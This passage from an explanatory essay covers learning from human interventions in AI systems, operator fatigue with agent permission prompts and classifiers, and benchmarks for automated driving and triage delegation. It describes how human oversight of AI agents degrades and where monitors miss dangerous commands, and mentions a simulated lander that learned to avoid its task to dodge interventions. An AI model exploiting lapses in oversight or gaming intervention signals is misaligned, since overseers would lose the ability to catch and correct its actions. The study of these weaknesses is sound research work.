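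Learning from interventions is harder in triage, partly because there are no agreed correct answers against which to check medics' labels. Another reason is that a medic may notice too late that the machine has sent the only ambulance to the wrong place, whereas the researchers chose only catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment.

### Methods that learn from takeovers

Later methods mostly differ in what they infer from a takeover. Some copy the operator's correction. Others, according to the short history in *UniIntervene++* (2026), treat the start of a takeover as a penalty, so they don't need the correction to be good.

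A machine that learns only to avoid takeovers may avoid the task as well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained with one method learned to stay away from the ground altogether. If medics stop a machine whenever it moves a casualty roughly, it may likewise learn never to move anyone. Pronovost and colleagues start with a policy that already knows something about the task and change it only as far as the interventions require. This gave consistent improvements, especially when interventions were rare or uninformative.

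Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the moments when the operator does nothing, on the assumption that the robot's actions were then good enough. In their model, the operator compares their own preferred action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort)

Φ turns the result into a probability, and a result of zero gives 50%. Suppose a medic's own action is worth 3, the machine's is worth 0 and the effort of intervening subtracts 1. If the medic correctly expects an action worth 0 from the machine, they will intervene about 98% of the time. If they wrongly expect an action worth 2.5, the probability falls to 31%. It also falls to 31% if they judge the machine correctly but the effort subtracts 3.5, perhaps because their hands are full. The value the medic places on each action is the same in all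 three cases.

The method worked well in small tests. A robot arm learned to fit a block through a hole with 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while competing methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted interventions better than a neural network did. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume operators have an accurate picture of the robot, and that their model does not account for how people watch and wait before taking over.

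In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were often poor. A method that penalises the last action before each takeover will therefore often penalise the wrong one. Q-OIL instead gives the robot a bonus for trying what the human did, without crediting the actions that led to the takeover, and the robot can later abandon the human's approach if another works better. It achieved success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods. Eight people are too few to establish how operators behave in general, but the study shows that a takeover can be a response to a period without progress rather than to the robot's last action.

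The largest of these studies, *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), collected 11,162 takeovers from vehicles on real roads in three Chinese cities. Over a third concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, so a takeover does not necessarily mean danger. Drivers also intervened too late or when the car's plan was fine, which fits the warning in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) that average drivers can't be expected to intervene consistently.

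Ren and colleagues therefore edited the record before training on it. They generated versions of each correction that started between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations on the car's own plans, and trained a model to score them all. When an alternative scored clearly higher than what had happened in the six seconds before a takeover, it became the new training target. In 587 reconstructed traffic scenes, the original system succeeded in 70.9%, a system that copied the drivers directly in 75.3%, and the new one in 81.6%. The new system's success rate was only about 75% when they limited the shift to half a second.

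In these simulations, other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car, so the results may not carry over fully to real roads. Success meant passing automated checks, mainly for collisions. The researchers could improve on the drivers' behaviour because their standard did not come from the drivers. An editor of medics' interventions would have no such standard for choosing between two casualties, and could easily remove one of the medics' values along with the delay.

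### What an intervention reveals, and what silence does

A medic who blocks a proposal must have noticed it, judged it bad enough to be worth the trouble, and had time to act. Each block therefore sets a minimum for how strongly the medic objected. Silence is much more ambiguous, because the medic may approve, be looking elsewhere, be too busy to respond, or trust the machine enough not to check. Saunders and colleagues' overseers were also supposed to let through moves that were merely poor, so even when they were paying full attention, their silence meant only that a move was not catastrophic.

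Doing nothing can even mean disagreement, depending on what happens by default. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a plant operator who ignores an AI system's warning about a pump because she wants to see whether the pump will keep working. She rejects the system's advice by doing nothing. If the system had been about to shut the pump down, doing nothing would have allowed the shutdown.

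In an invented example, a triage machine makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad. Sixty are obvious errors, such as sending help to an empty stretcher, and the medic overseeing the machine blocks them all. The other 40 would leave a quietly deteriorating casualty unattended, and the medic blocks only ten. The medic therefore misses 30% of the bad proposals, and a learner that treats all silence as consent would count those 30 as approved.

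| Kind of proposal | Number | Blocked by the medic | Learner's estimate that it is bad | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 0 | 0% | Allow |
| Obvious error | 60 | 60 | 100% | Block |
| Quiet error | 40 | 10 | 25% | Allow |

The learner blocks a kind of proposal if proposals of that kind seem more likely to be bad than good. It misses all 40 quiet errors, so it is less careful than the medic it learned from. But an evaluator who used the medic's record as the answer key would give it 99%, because it agrees with that record on 990 of the 1,000 proposals.

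The learner allows the quiet errors because the medic's misses are concentrated there. If the medic had missed 30% of both kinds at random, the learner would have estimated a 70% chance that each was bad and blocked them all, doing better than the medic. Random misses would still mislead the learner about proposals that are only sometimes bad. A kind that is bad 60% of the time would appear bad only 42% of the time, and the learner would allow it. A designer who knows that the medic catches 70% of errors can correct for this by dividing the estimate by 0.7. But the same correction raises the estimate for quiet errors only from 25% to 36%, so the learner would still allow them. The designer needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error, which the intervention record does not contain.

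Some researchers avoid the problem by replacing the human supervisor with a program. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert driving program takes over a simulated car under fixed conditions, for example when a collision is less than a second away. The program is never distracted, so the absence of an intervention reliably means that no condition applied. However, its interventions reflect the designers' judgement about when to step in, not an operator's.

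### How the machine changes the operator

Suppose the hospital now lets the learner screen proposals before the medic sees them. It removes the 60 obvious errors, which lowers the share of bad proposals reaching the medic from 10% to about 4%. The medic comes to rely on the machine, checks less carefully and catches four of the 40 quiet errors instead of ten. Interventions fall from 70 to four, but the number of bad proposals carried out rises from 30 to 36. If the hospital retrains the learner on the new record, its estimated probability that a quiet error is bad will drop from 25% to 10%.

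By itself, a fall in interventions is therefore a poor measure of improvement. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a study of robot hands, uses the share of steps on which a human intervened as its main measure. This is reasonable if the supervisor stays equally attentive and someone also counts failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that fewer interventions may not mean improvement if failures increase. It also recommends recording the machine's proposed action separately from the action carried out, because a human rescue can otherwise look like a success for the machine.

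The best experimental evidence on declining attention in these settings concerns AI agents, which use tools to act on a person's behalf. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

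Fatigue or growing trust could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why 83% approved the command even near the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized the command's position. If it did not, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by approving everything quickly.

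Anthropic published the result to support a commercial decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated classifier called auto mode. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the remaining 11% would still have gone through. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier wrongly blocked in this experiment, so the comparison leaves out these errors.

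### What approval rates measure

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone could reflect excellent supervision or almost none, because the approval rate depends on how often the agent proposes something bad as well as on how closely users look. If 30 of 1,000 commands are bad, a user who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who rejects 30 commands at random has the same rate but will catch only about one of the bad ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than preference.

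Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do object when they can consider a whole approach. A designer who wants to learn their priorities would therefore probably learn more from plans than from single commands. A rejection is still ambiguous, because the user may object to one step or to the entire approach.

Interruptions provide a record of operators' decisions beyond their approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. *From Delegation to Action Approval*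 (2026) similarly found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. An analyst who had only the approvals would wrongly conclude that these developers had stopped supervising.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. A user who has turned off approvals can no longer object at a prompt, so an objection that once counted as a rejection now counts as an interruption. People who disliked the product may also have left before they became experienced. Many interruptions have nothing to do with a bad action. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and the researchers could not check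 the conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

Users also choose when to supervise. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed, but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. His approvals therefore come mostly from sensitive work, so a model trained on them would have few examples of how he judges routine work. In an interview with Willison, a member of the Claude Code team says she read every prompt of an early version extremely carefully and often said no, then delegated more with each new model. An approval from her first months would look the same in a log as one from a year later.

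### Recovering independent judgement

The most direct remedy is to ask for the operator's decision before showing the machine's. Suppose a medic writes down whom they would treat in 100 cases and agrees with the machine in 70. After seeing the machine's proposals, the medic changes 20 of the other 30 answers to match. An ordinary approval log would show 90% agreement, although the medic independently agreed with the machine in only 70% of cases. Some of the changes may be improvements, for example if the machine's proposal revealed an injury the medic had overlooked, so it helps to record the reason for each change.

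Asking first takes time that a medic may not have, but doing so in a random sample of cases is enough to estimate the difference. Operators can also state rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving every action, letting a model decide and refer some decisions to the user, and writing standing rules before the agent starts. It also checks whether later outcomes match the preferences people gave earlier for the same actions. Standing rules aren't influenced by the particular proposal, but people may not foresee the case that arises.

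Neither method removes the influence of long experience with the machine. A medic who has worked with it for a year may have come to decide cases the way it does, even before seeing its answer. The hospital should therefore collect part of its baseline before it introduces the machine, or from medics who have never used it.

Evaluators can measure an operator's attention with seeded test cases. They insert proposals known to be wrong and count how many the operator catches, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The evaluator must make sure that nobody can carry out these proposals. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did nothing dangerous. A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate. If an operator catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The seeds also have to resemble the machine's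 real errors, because a medic who catches every error involving an empty stretcher may still miss one involving a quiet casualty.

Seeds can show when the medic was paying attention, even though they cannot test choices that have no wrong answer. If a medic fails to object to a proposal to treat someone who has already left by ambulance, a researcher has good reason to discount that medic's silence on the next few proposals.

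Reviewers can later check the actions that nobody flagged. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the medic left 930 unblocked, and 30 of them were bad. Reviewers who examined 200 of the 930 at random would find six or seven bad ones on average, which would put their estimate of the total near 30, give or take about 20. They could narrow the range by oversampling the kinds of cases where they suspect misses, as long as they adjust the estimate for this. Reviewers should see only what the medic could have seen at the time, not the outcome. Such reviews require a log, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

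Reviewers can more easily see that a medic overlooked a casualty than work out what a medic who did not intervene preferred. If the medic let the machine treat the survivable casualty first, a reviewer who would have chosen the critical one cannot tell from the log whether the medic agreed with the machine or was not watching. The reviewer could ask the medic, but the experiments on choice blindness showed that people can argue fluently for choices they never made. It is more reliable to give the medic the same case some weeks later, without the machine's proposal, and see whom they treat first.

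## The competent and careful human driver as a benchmark

In automated driving, the human baseline is mainly a standard for measuring vehicles. Regulators want a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, so they have to define how such a person drives. They can use the crash rates of the driving population, which average over everyone on the road. They can also simulate an attentive driver in the same emergency as the vehicle, or write a list of behaviours for an examiner to check, much as in a driving test.

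The choice matters because each method can pass a vehicle that another would fail, as these invented vehicles show.

| Vehicle | Crash rates | Simulated attentive driver | Examiner's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes almost instantly, but does not slow down for children near parked cars | Pass, if fast braking prevents enough crashes elsewhere | Pass | Fail |
| Keeps well clear of hazards, but brakes half a second late in an emergency | Pass, because it has few emergencies | Fail | Pass, if no emergency happens during the test |
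| Drives well until a faulty software update reaches the whole fleet | Fail | Pass, if tested before the update | Pass, if tested before the update |

### Crash rates of the driving population

Much of the published evidence comes from Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis. Waymo's summary of a peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Regardless of fault, the vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

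Waymo has since extended its analysis to over 270 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841. That implies about 185 crashes for its vehicles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Serious crashes are rare, so that last figure is less certain. In data to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer of them, a reduction of 47, which implies that its cars had three where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, even if the estimate of 50 is exact. Deaths are rarer still. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US rate at about one per 74 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to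 drive about 222 million miles without a death to show that it does better.

These comparisons are fair only if the human drivers faced similar conditions. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and five on city streets, and drive equally far on both, so their average is three. A vehicle that drives only on motorways and has two crashes per million miles beats that average, although it crashes twice as often as human drivers on the same roads. Waymo therefore uses human crash rates for surface streets, excluding motorways, in the areas where it operates. Even within one city, traffic, weather and time of day can differ.

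Crash rates for human drivers and automated vehicles must also cover the same kinds of crash to be comparable. An automated vehicle can log every scrape, while many human drivers never report theirs. If human drivers have ten crashes per million miles but report only four, an automated vehicle that has eight and reports them all will appear twice as dangerous, even though it crashes less often. Waymo (2023) suggested comparing only events that human drivers would typically report, such as the two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles.

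Matching does not remove drunk or distracted drivers from the human average. If they cause 40% of injury crashes but drive 10% of the miles, everyone else has injury crashes at two thirds of the average rate. An 82% reduction against the average would then be a 73% reduction against these safer drivers. That would still be a large improvement, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so the correction depends on an estimate of that mileage.

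The car can also account for some of the difference. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking. In their example, a person driving the same car would do better than the computer, but a comparison with people driving older cars would not show this.

Koopman and Widen's most serious objection is that a fleet can reduce total deaths and still drive unacceptably. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. A court would not accept a human driver's years of safe driving as an excuse for running a stop sign. Koopman and Widen still want regulators to compare crash rates, but as one requirement among several.

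### NIEON and the moment of surprise

Evaluators can use a simulated driver to judge a single crash. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents someone who is always sober, awake and watching the road ahead. Waymo acknowledges that no such driver exists.

The main difficulty is deciding when the driver's response time begins. Laboratory studies time it from a light or sound, but a situation on the road may become dangerous gradually. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that NIEON starts timing when events begin to violate the driver's expectations, which the researchers call surprise. The response time then depends on how fast the situation develops, so the simulated driver responds faster when the car ahead brakes hard than when it slows gently. A separate part of the model simulates the evasive manoeuvre.

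*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with the Waymo Driver, an automated driving system. Waymo developed both, and all four researchers were affiliated with the company. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which the Waymo Driver had to respond to another road user's sudden action.

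| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo Driver left 7% of the original risk, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. But 16 conflicts are a small sample. Although the publication date is April 2026, Waymo had already released the same figures in September 2022, so they do not measure its current software.

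The study also tests only what happens once a conflict has begun. NIEON inherits the tested vehicle's behaviour up to that point, including its speed. If the vehicle approaches a row of parked cars too fast, so does the simulated human, and the comparison cannot detect the mistake. The comparison also leaves out good driving that prevents conflicts. In its earlier simulations, Waymo found that its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn.

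### Koopman's objection

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo said its vehicle had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

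The safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026) points to the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the other children, all visible during the morning drop-off. NIEON measures the response to a child who has already run out, so it leaves out the caution that these conditions warranted. According to Axios, Koopman also said that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and argued that a careful driver might even have taken another route.

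A rough calculation suggests that driving slightly slower could have achieved much of the reduction in impact speed that Waymo credits to faster braking. If the modelled human took one second to respond and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, slowing only from 17 to 14 mph means that the driver was about 9 metres from the point of impact when the one-second response began. With the same distance and response, a driver going 15 mph would have hit the child at about 8 mph, and one going 13 mph would have stopped in time. The real distance and response time may have been different.

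Koopman wrote about a week after the crash and acknowledged that he did not know whether the vehicle had adjusted its behaviour. A later preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives some support to each side. The vehicle was going 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, but it was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone and had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It had also just turned a corner, so its speed may reflect the turn more than any caution about children.

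The best reply to Koopman is that anyone can say after a crash that the driver should have been slower. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in a newsletter that supports automated driving, argues that a machine needs guidance beforehand, or every crash will count as proof of carelessness. It also warns that a strict standard could delay vehicles that are already safer than the average driver. But it accepts Koopman's point about Santa Monica, because any experienced driver would have recognised the danger at the time. It proposes fixed requirements for places where the risk is obvious, such as school zones and roadworks. Elsewhere, regulators would promise not to treat a bad outcome as automatic evidence of fault. This would solve much of the hindsight problem, but someone would still have to set the speed for a school street.

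### ReD and the choice of manoeuvre

Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), simulates more of what a driver does. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. The model treats driving as an attempt to keep events close to what the driver expects and prefers, such as making progress without a collision.

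The simulated driver first updates their beliefs about the other vehicle. They infer its speed from how large it looks and how fast its image grows, and do not notice growth slower than a threshold rate. The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If that vehicle starts to break a rule, the model stops giving the lawful paths extra weight.

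Surprise then accumulates while the driver's current plan looks bad:

new total = old total + gain × surprise at this moment

Here surprise measures how far the plan's expected results fall short of what the driver prefers, and the gain controls how quickly surprise accumulates. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan. In an invented example, a sudden hazard adds a quarter of the threshold every 0.2 seconds, so the driver replans after 0.8 seconds. If a hazard adds a twentieth of the threshold each time, the driver replans after 4 seconds.

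To choose a manoeuvre, the model compares a limited number of plans for braking, steering or both. It ranks plans higher if they avoid a collision or reduce the impact speed, keep a safe margin, stay in the lane, maintain the desired speed and avoid harsh movements. It also gives some weight to reducing uncertainty. If the new plan turns out badly, surprise builds up again and the driver replans.

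In one simulation, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 more, so the car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those measured in a driving simulator with people, and it reproduced which version led to more crashes. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about how people respond, though each version had only 26 human responses.

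It is weaker evidence for Waymo's claim that ReD represents a *careful* driver. The researchers tuned the model to resemble people in driving studies, including their failures. When an oncoming car headed straight at the driver at a medium angle, most human participants crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut this to 51.6%. A vehicle that crashed in 70% of runs would do better than the original model but worse than the modified one. Which version to use as the benchmark depends on whether regulators want to know what people do or what they could reasonably demand.

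Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risk and avoids a conflict, which would answer Koopman's objection, but the published tests do not show that it can. In all three test situations, another car caused the danger, and the driver could do little to learn more beforehand. Turning off the model's preference for reducing uncertainty did not significantly change which manoeuvre it chose. Schumann and colleagues leave two matters relevant to the school street for future work: the perception of a pedestrian walking into the road, and situations with several road users hidden behind obstacles.

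Their framework could still represent the missing caution. An earlier version covered ordinary driving past obstacles that block the view, and the preference for reducing uncertainty affects behaviour when the driver cannot see everything. The model also assumes that other people will follow the rules. Without this assumption, it avoided nearly every crash in the turning-car test but drove too cautiously in ordinary traffic. A designer could weaken the assumption near a school, where a child may well run into the road, and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

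Evaluators would also have to start the simulation before the child appears. If ReD takes over only at that moment, it will start at the vehicle's existing speed, as NIEON does. Starting it a block earlier would let it choose its own speed, so the comparison would include the decision that Koopman cares about. Waymo's announcement reports no results comparing its own vehicles with ReD, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers could try such a test.

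### Behaviours that an examiner can check

Britain defines the standard mainly through behaviour. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, contains the draft Statement of Safety Principles.

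The draft has ten principles. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, deal with hazards proactively, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone and take particular care around the people most at risk. The rest cover emergency services, the limits of the vehicle's design and the places where it will operate.

The third principle comes closest to Koopman's view, because it covers potential hazards as well as existing ones. An examiner could fail a vehicle for driving too fast past a school queue even if no child ran out. However, the draft does not specify how slowly the vehicle should have gone.

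The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce enough data soon, and crash figures arrive only after the government must decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The department assumes that vehicles behaving like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer, and its annual monitoring should help to test that assumption.

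Under the tenth principle, developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding people driving in comparable places, rather than everyone on the road. This requirement is sensible, but it will be hard to meet with ordinary crash statistics, which also include careless drivers.

Respondents to an earlier call for evidence disagreed about how demanding the standard should be. Some thought that matching a careful human was too modest a goal for a machine that never gets tired. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. According to the Department for Transport's summary, several also argued that comparing vehicles with an average driver could entrench a low standard. The department chose equivalence to a careful and competent driver as the minimum, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard that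 could be measured.

Members of the public also tend to think about driving in terms of behaviour. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, but knew little about collision rates. Rural groups emphasised visibility and road conditions, while urban groups talked more about pedestrians.

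Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was above average driving. But they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents they considered. The researchers recommended describing the standard as that of only the very best drivers, which is much more demanding than "better than average". The department's draft could be read either way. Participants also distrusted information from manufacturers and preferred independent certification and real-world safety data, so a reference model that a manufacturer builds and applies to its own vehicles would probably not satisfy them.

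According to the British consultation, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a more specific definition for systems that keep a car in its lane. It would define a competent and careful driver as someone skilled enough to qualify for the training programme for driving examiners. This is an expert standard, and its advantage is that evaluators can test real drivers who meet it. They could ask 50 of them to drive past a school at drop-off time, record their speeds, and check where an automated vehicle's speed falls in that range. This would give a measured human baseline for caution, which neither crash rates nor NIEON provides.

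According to the Department for Transport, the UN regulation on automated driving also requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It combines this general aim with checks on the manufacturer's safety management and testing, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is in use. In June 2026, the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A shared phrase would make it easier to approve vehicles across borders, but British and Dutch examiners could still apply it differently.

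### The ethical content of careful driving

A driver who slows down near children accepts a small delay to reduce the danger to someone else. Careful driving involves many such judgements, including how much room to give a cyclist and how far to trust another driver to stop. Most of these judgements don't lead to a crash, so they rarely appear in crash records, but an examiner can observe them.

The benchmark is less useful for deciding how a whole fleet should distribute risk among road users. Koopman and Widen cite the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, yet many people would reject it. No individual driver faces that choice, so studying careful drivers cannot settle it. The British draft has a separate instruction for developers to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

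Careful driving also gives little guidance on whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable. ReD treats a slower impact as better, but its published tests involved only other cars, and it measures severity by collision speed rather than by who gets hurt. The British draft calls for the vehicle to minimise potential harm, which leaves open how to compare a serious injury to one person with minor injuries to several. Koopman and Widen suggest that once harm to someone seems likely, the vehicle may try to reduce it but may not steer into a person who was not already in danger. Under that rule, a car could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They defend the rule as workable until people agree on something better, and do not claim that competent drivers already follow it.

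## Testing machine judgement where experts disagree

Evaluators of automated cars can agree that a collision is a bad result. The hardest triage cases have no such agreed result, because trusted medics disagree about which casualty to treat first. DARPA's approach was to show the machine's decisions to the people who might have to rely on it and ask whether they would hand decisions over to it.

### The blind delegation test

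In a blind delegation test, experts compare decision-makers without knowing which are people and which are machines. The evaluator gives all the decision-makers the same cases, removes anything that identifies them from their responses, and shows the responses to each expert. The expert then says which decision-maker should take over when the expert cannot decide in person.

Hiding the source keeps experts' general opinions of AI from biasing the result, which they could do in either direction. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. They also cite Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, apparently because an AI without motives of its own seemed easier to control.

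In the field, however, a medic will know that the delegate is a machine, and may reasonably care. If a human colleague makes eight sensible decisions, the medic can infer a lot about the ninth, because the colleague presumably shares their training and common sense, but a machine with the same record may still do something bizarre. People seem to expect this. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. An evaluator could reveal the source after the blind choice and ask again, to measure how much knowing the source changes the answer.

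### The trial with 64 military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics. The results cover 64 of the 75. The researchers measured each person's attributes with probes, then picked the AI targets closest to and furthest from that person's profile. Participants saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and an unsteered baseline, and rated their trust in each.

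Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 over 189 ratings when the systems had a target for one attribute and 0.23 over 256 ratings when they had targets for several. At 0.22, alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow bell curves, then of two ratings picked at random, the one for the better-aligned system will show higher trust about 57% of the time. The true value of the 0.22 correlation could plausibly lie between 0.08 and 0.35, and the range would probably be wider if it accounted for each person giving several ratings.

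The real link may be stronger than measured, because a trust rating and a short set of probes are both noisy measures. But a hospital choosing between two machines would have only the noisy score to use.

When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of only 0.22. People differ in how much they trust systems in general, which weakens a correlation across people but doesn't affect each person's direct comparison of two systems. A forced choice also records which system a person prefers but not by how much. On a five-point trust scale, an average advantage of 0.3 points would be enough to produce 85% if it varied little between choices (a standard deviation of 0.29).

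Chance cannot explain the 85%. Even if each of the 64 participants had made only one independent choice, the plausible range would be about 74% to 92%. The figure also equals the goal for the programme's second phase. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, which built some of the systems, reports that this phase aimed to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%.

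McVay and colleagues also report that each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of delegation by 2.75. For a participant with a 50% chance of choosing the aligned system, one more unit would raise that chance to 73%. McVay and colleagues do not define the unit. If alignment runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the whole distance from no match to a perfect match. The effect is much larger if they standardised the scores, because one unit would then be an ordinary difference between two systems.

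Participants could not reject both systems, so the 85% does not measure how many would entrust a real casualty to either. McVay and colleagues also list no human among the decision-makers, although DARPA's original design called for one. A system could easily beat an unsteered language model and still do worse than almost any human colleague. They do not state whether participants knew that the decisions came from an AI.

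*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making in October 2025, concerns decisions such as the triage of critical casualties. The conclusion in its title is the same as the trial's, but the paper would be independent support only if it drew on different participants.

### Trials with civilians and British medics

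Cohn and colleagues' earlier trust studies gave mixed results, so it matters whether the link between matching choices and trust appears in other groups. Smith and colleagues recruited most of their 263 civilian participants through Reddit. Participants chose between casualties in one written scenario, then saw an AI system make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario with different injuries. The study used four such pairs of scenarios. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched as when they differed, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable rating to about 65%.

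Part of this effect may come from the questions. Participants rated statements about the system's trustworthiness and about its alignment with their own approach. People who had just watched the system make the same choices they had would naturally agree with the statements about alignment, whether or not they trusted it.

The study also tested the effect of explanations. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically and a third had none. Showing the explanation automatically made practically no difference compared with the button (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.82). Trust seemed lower without any explanation (odds ratio 0.64), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

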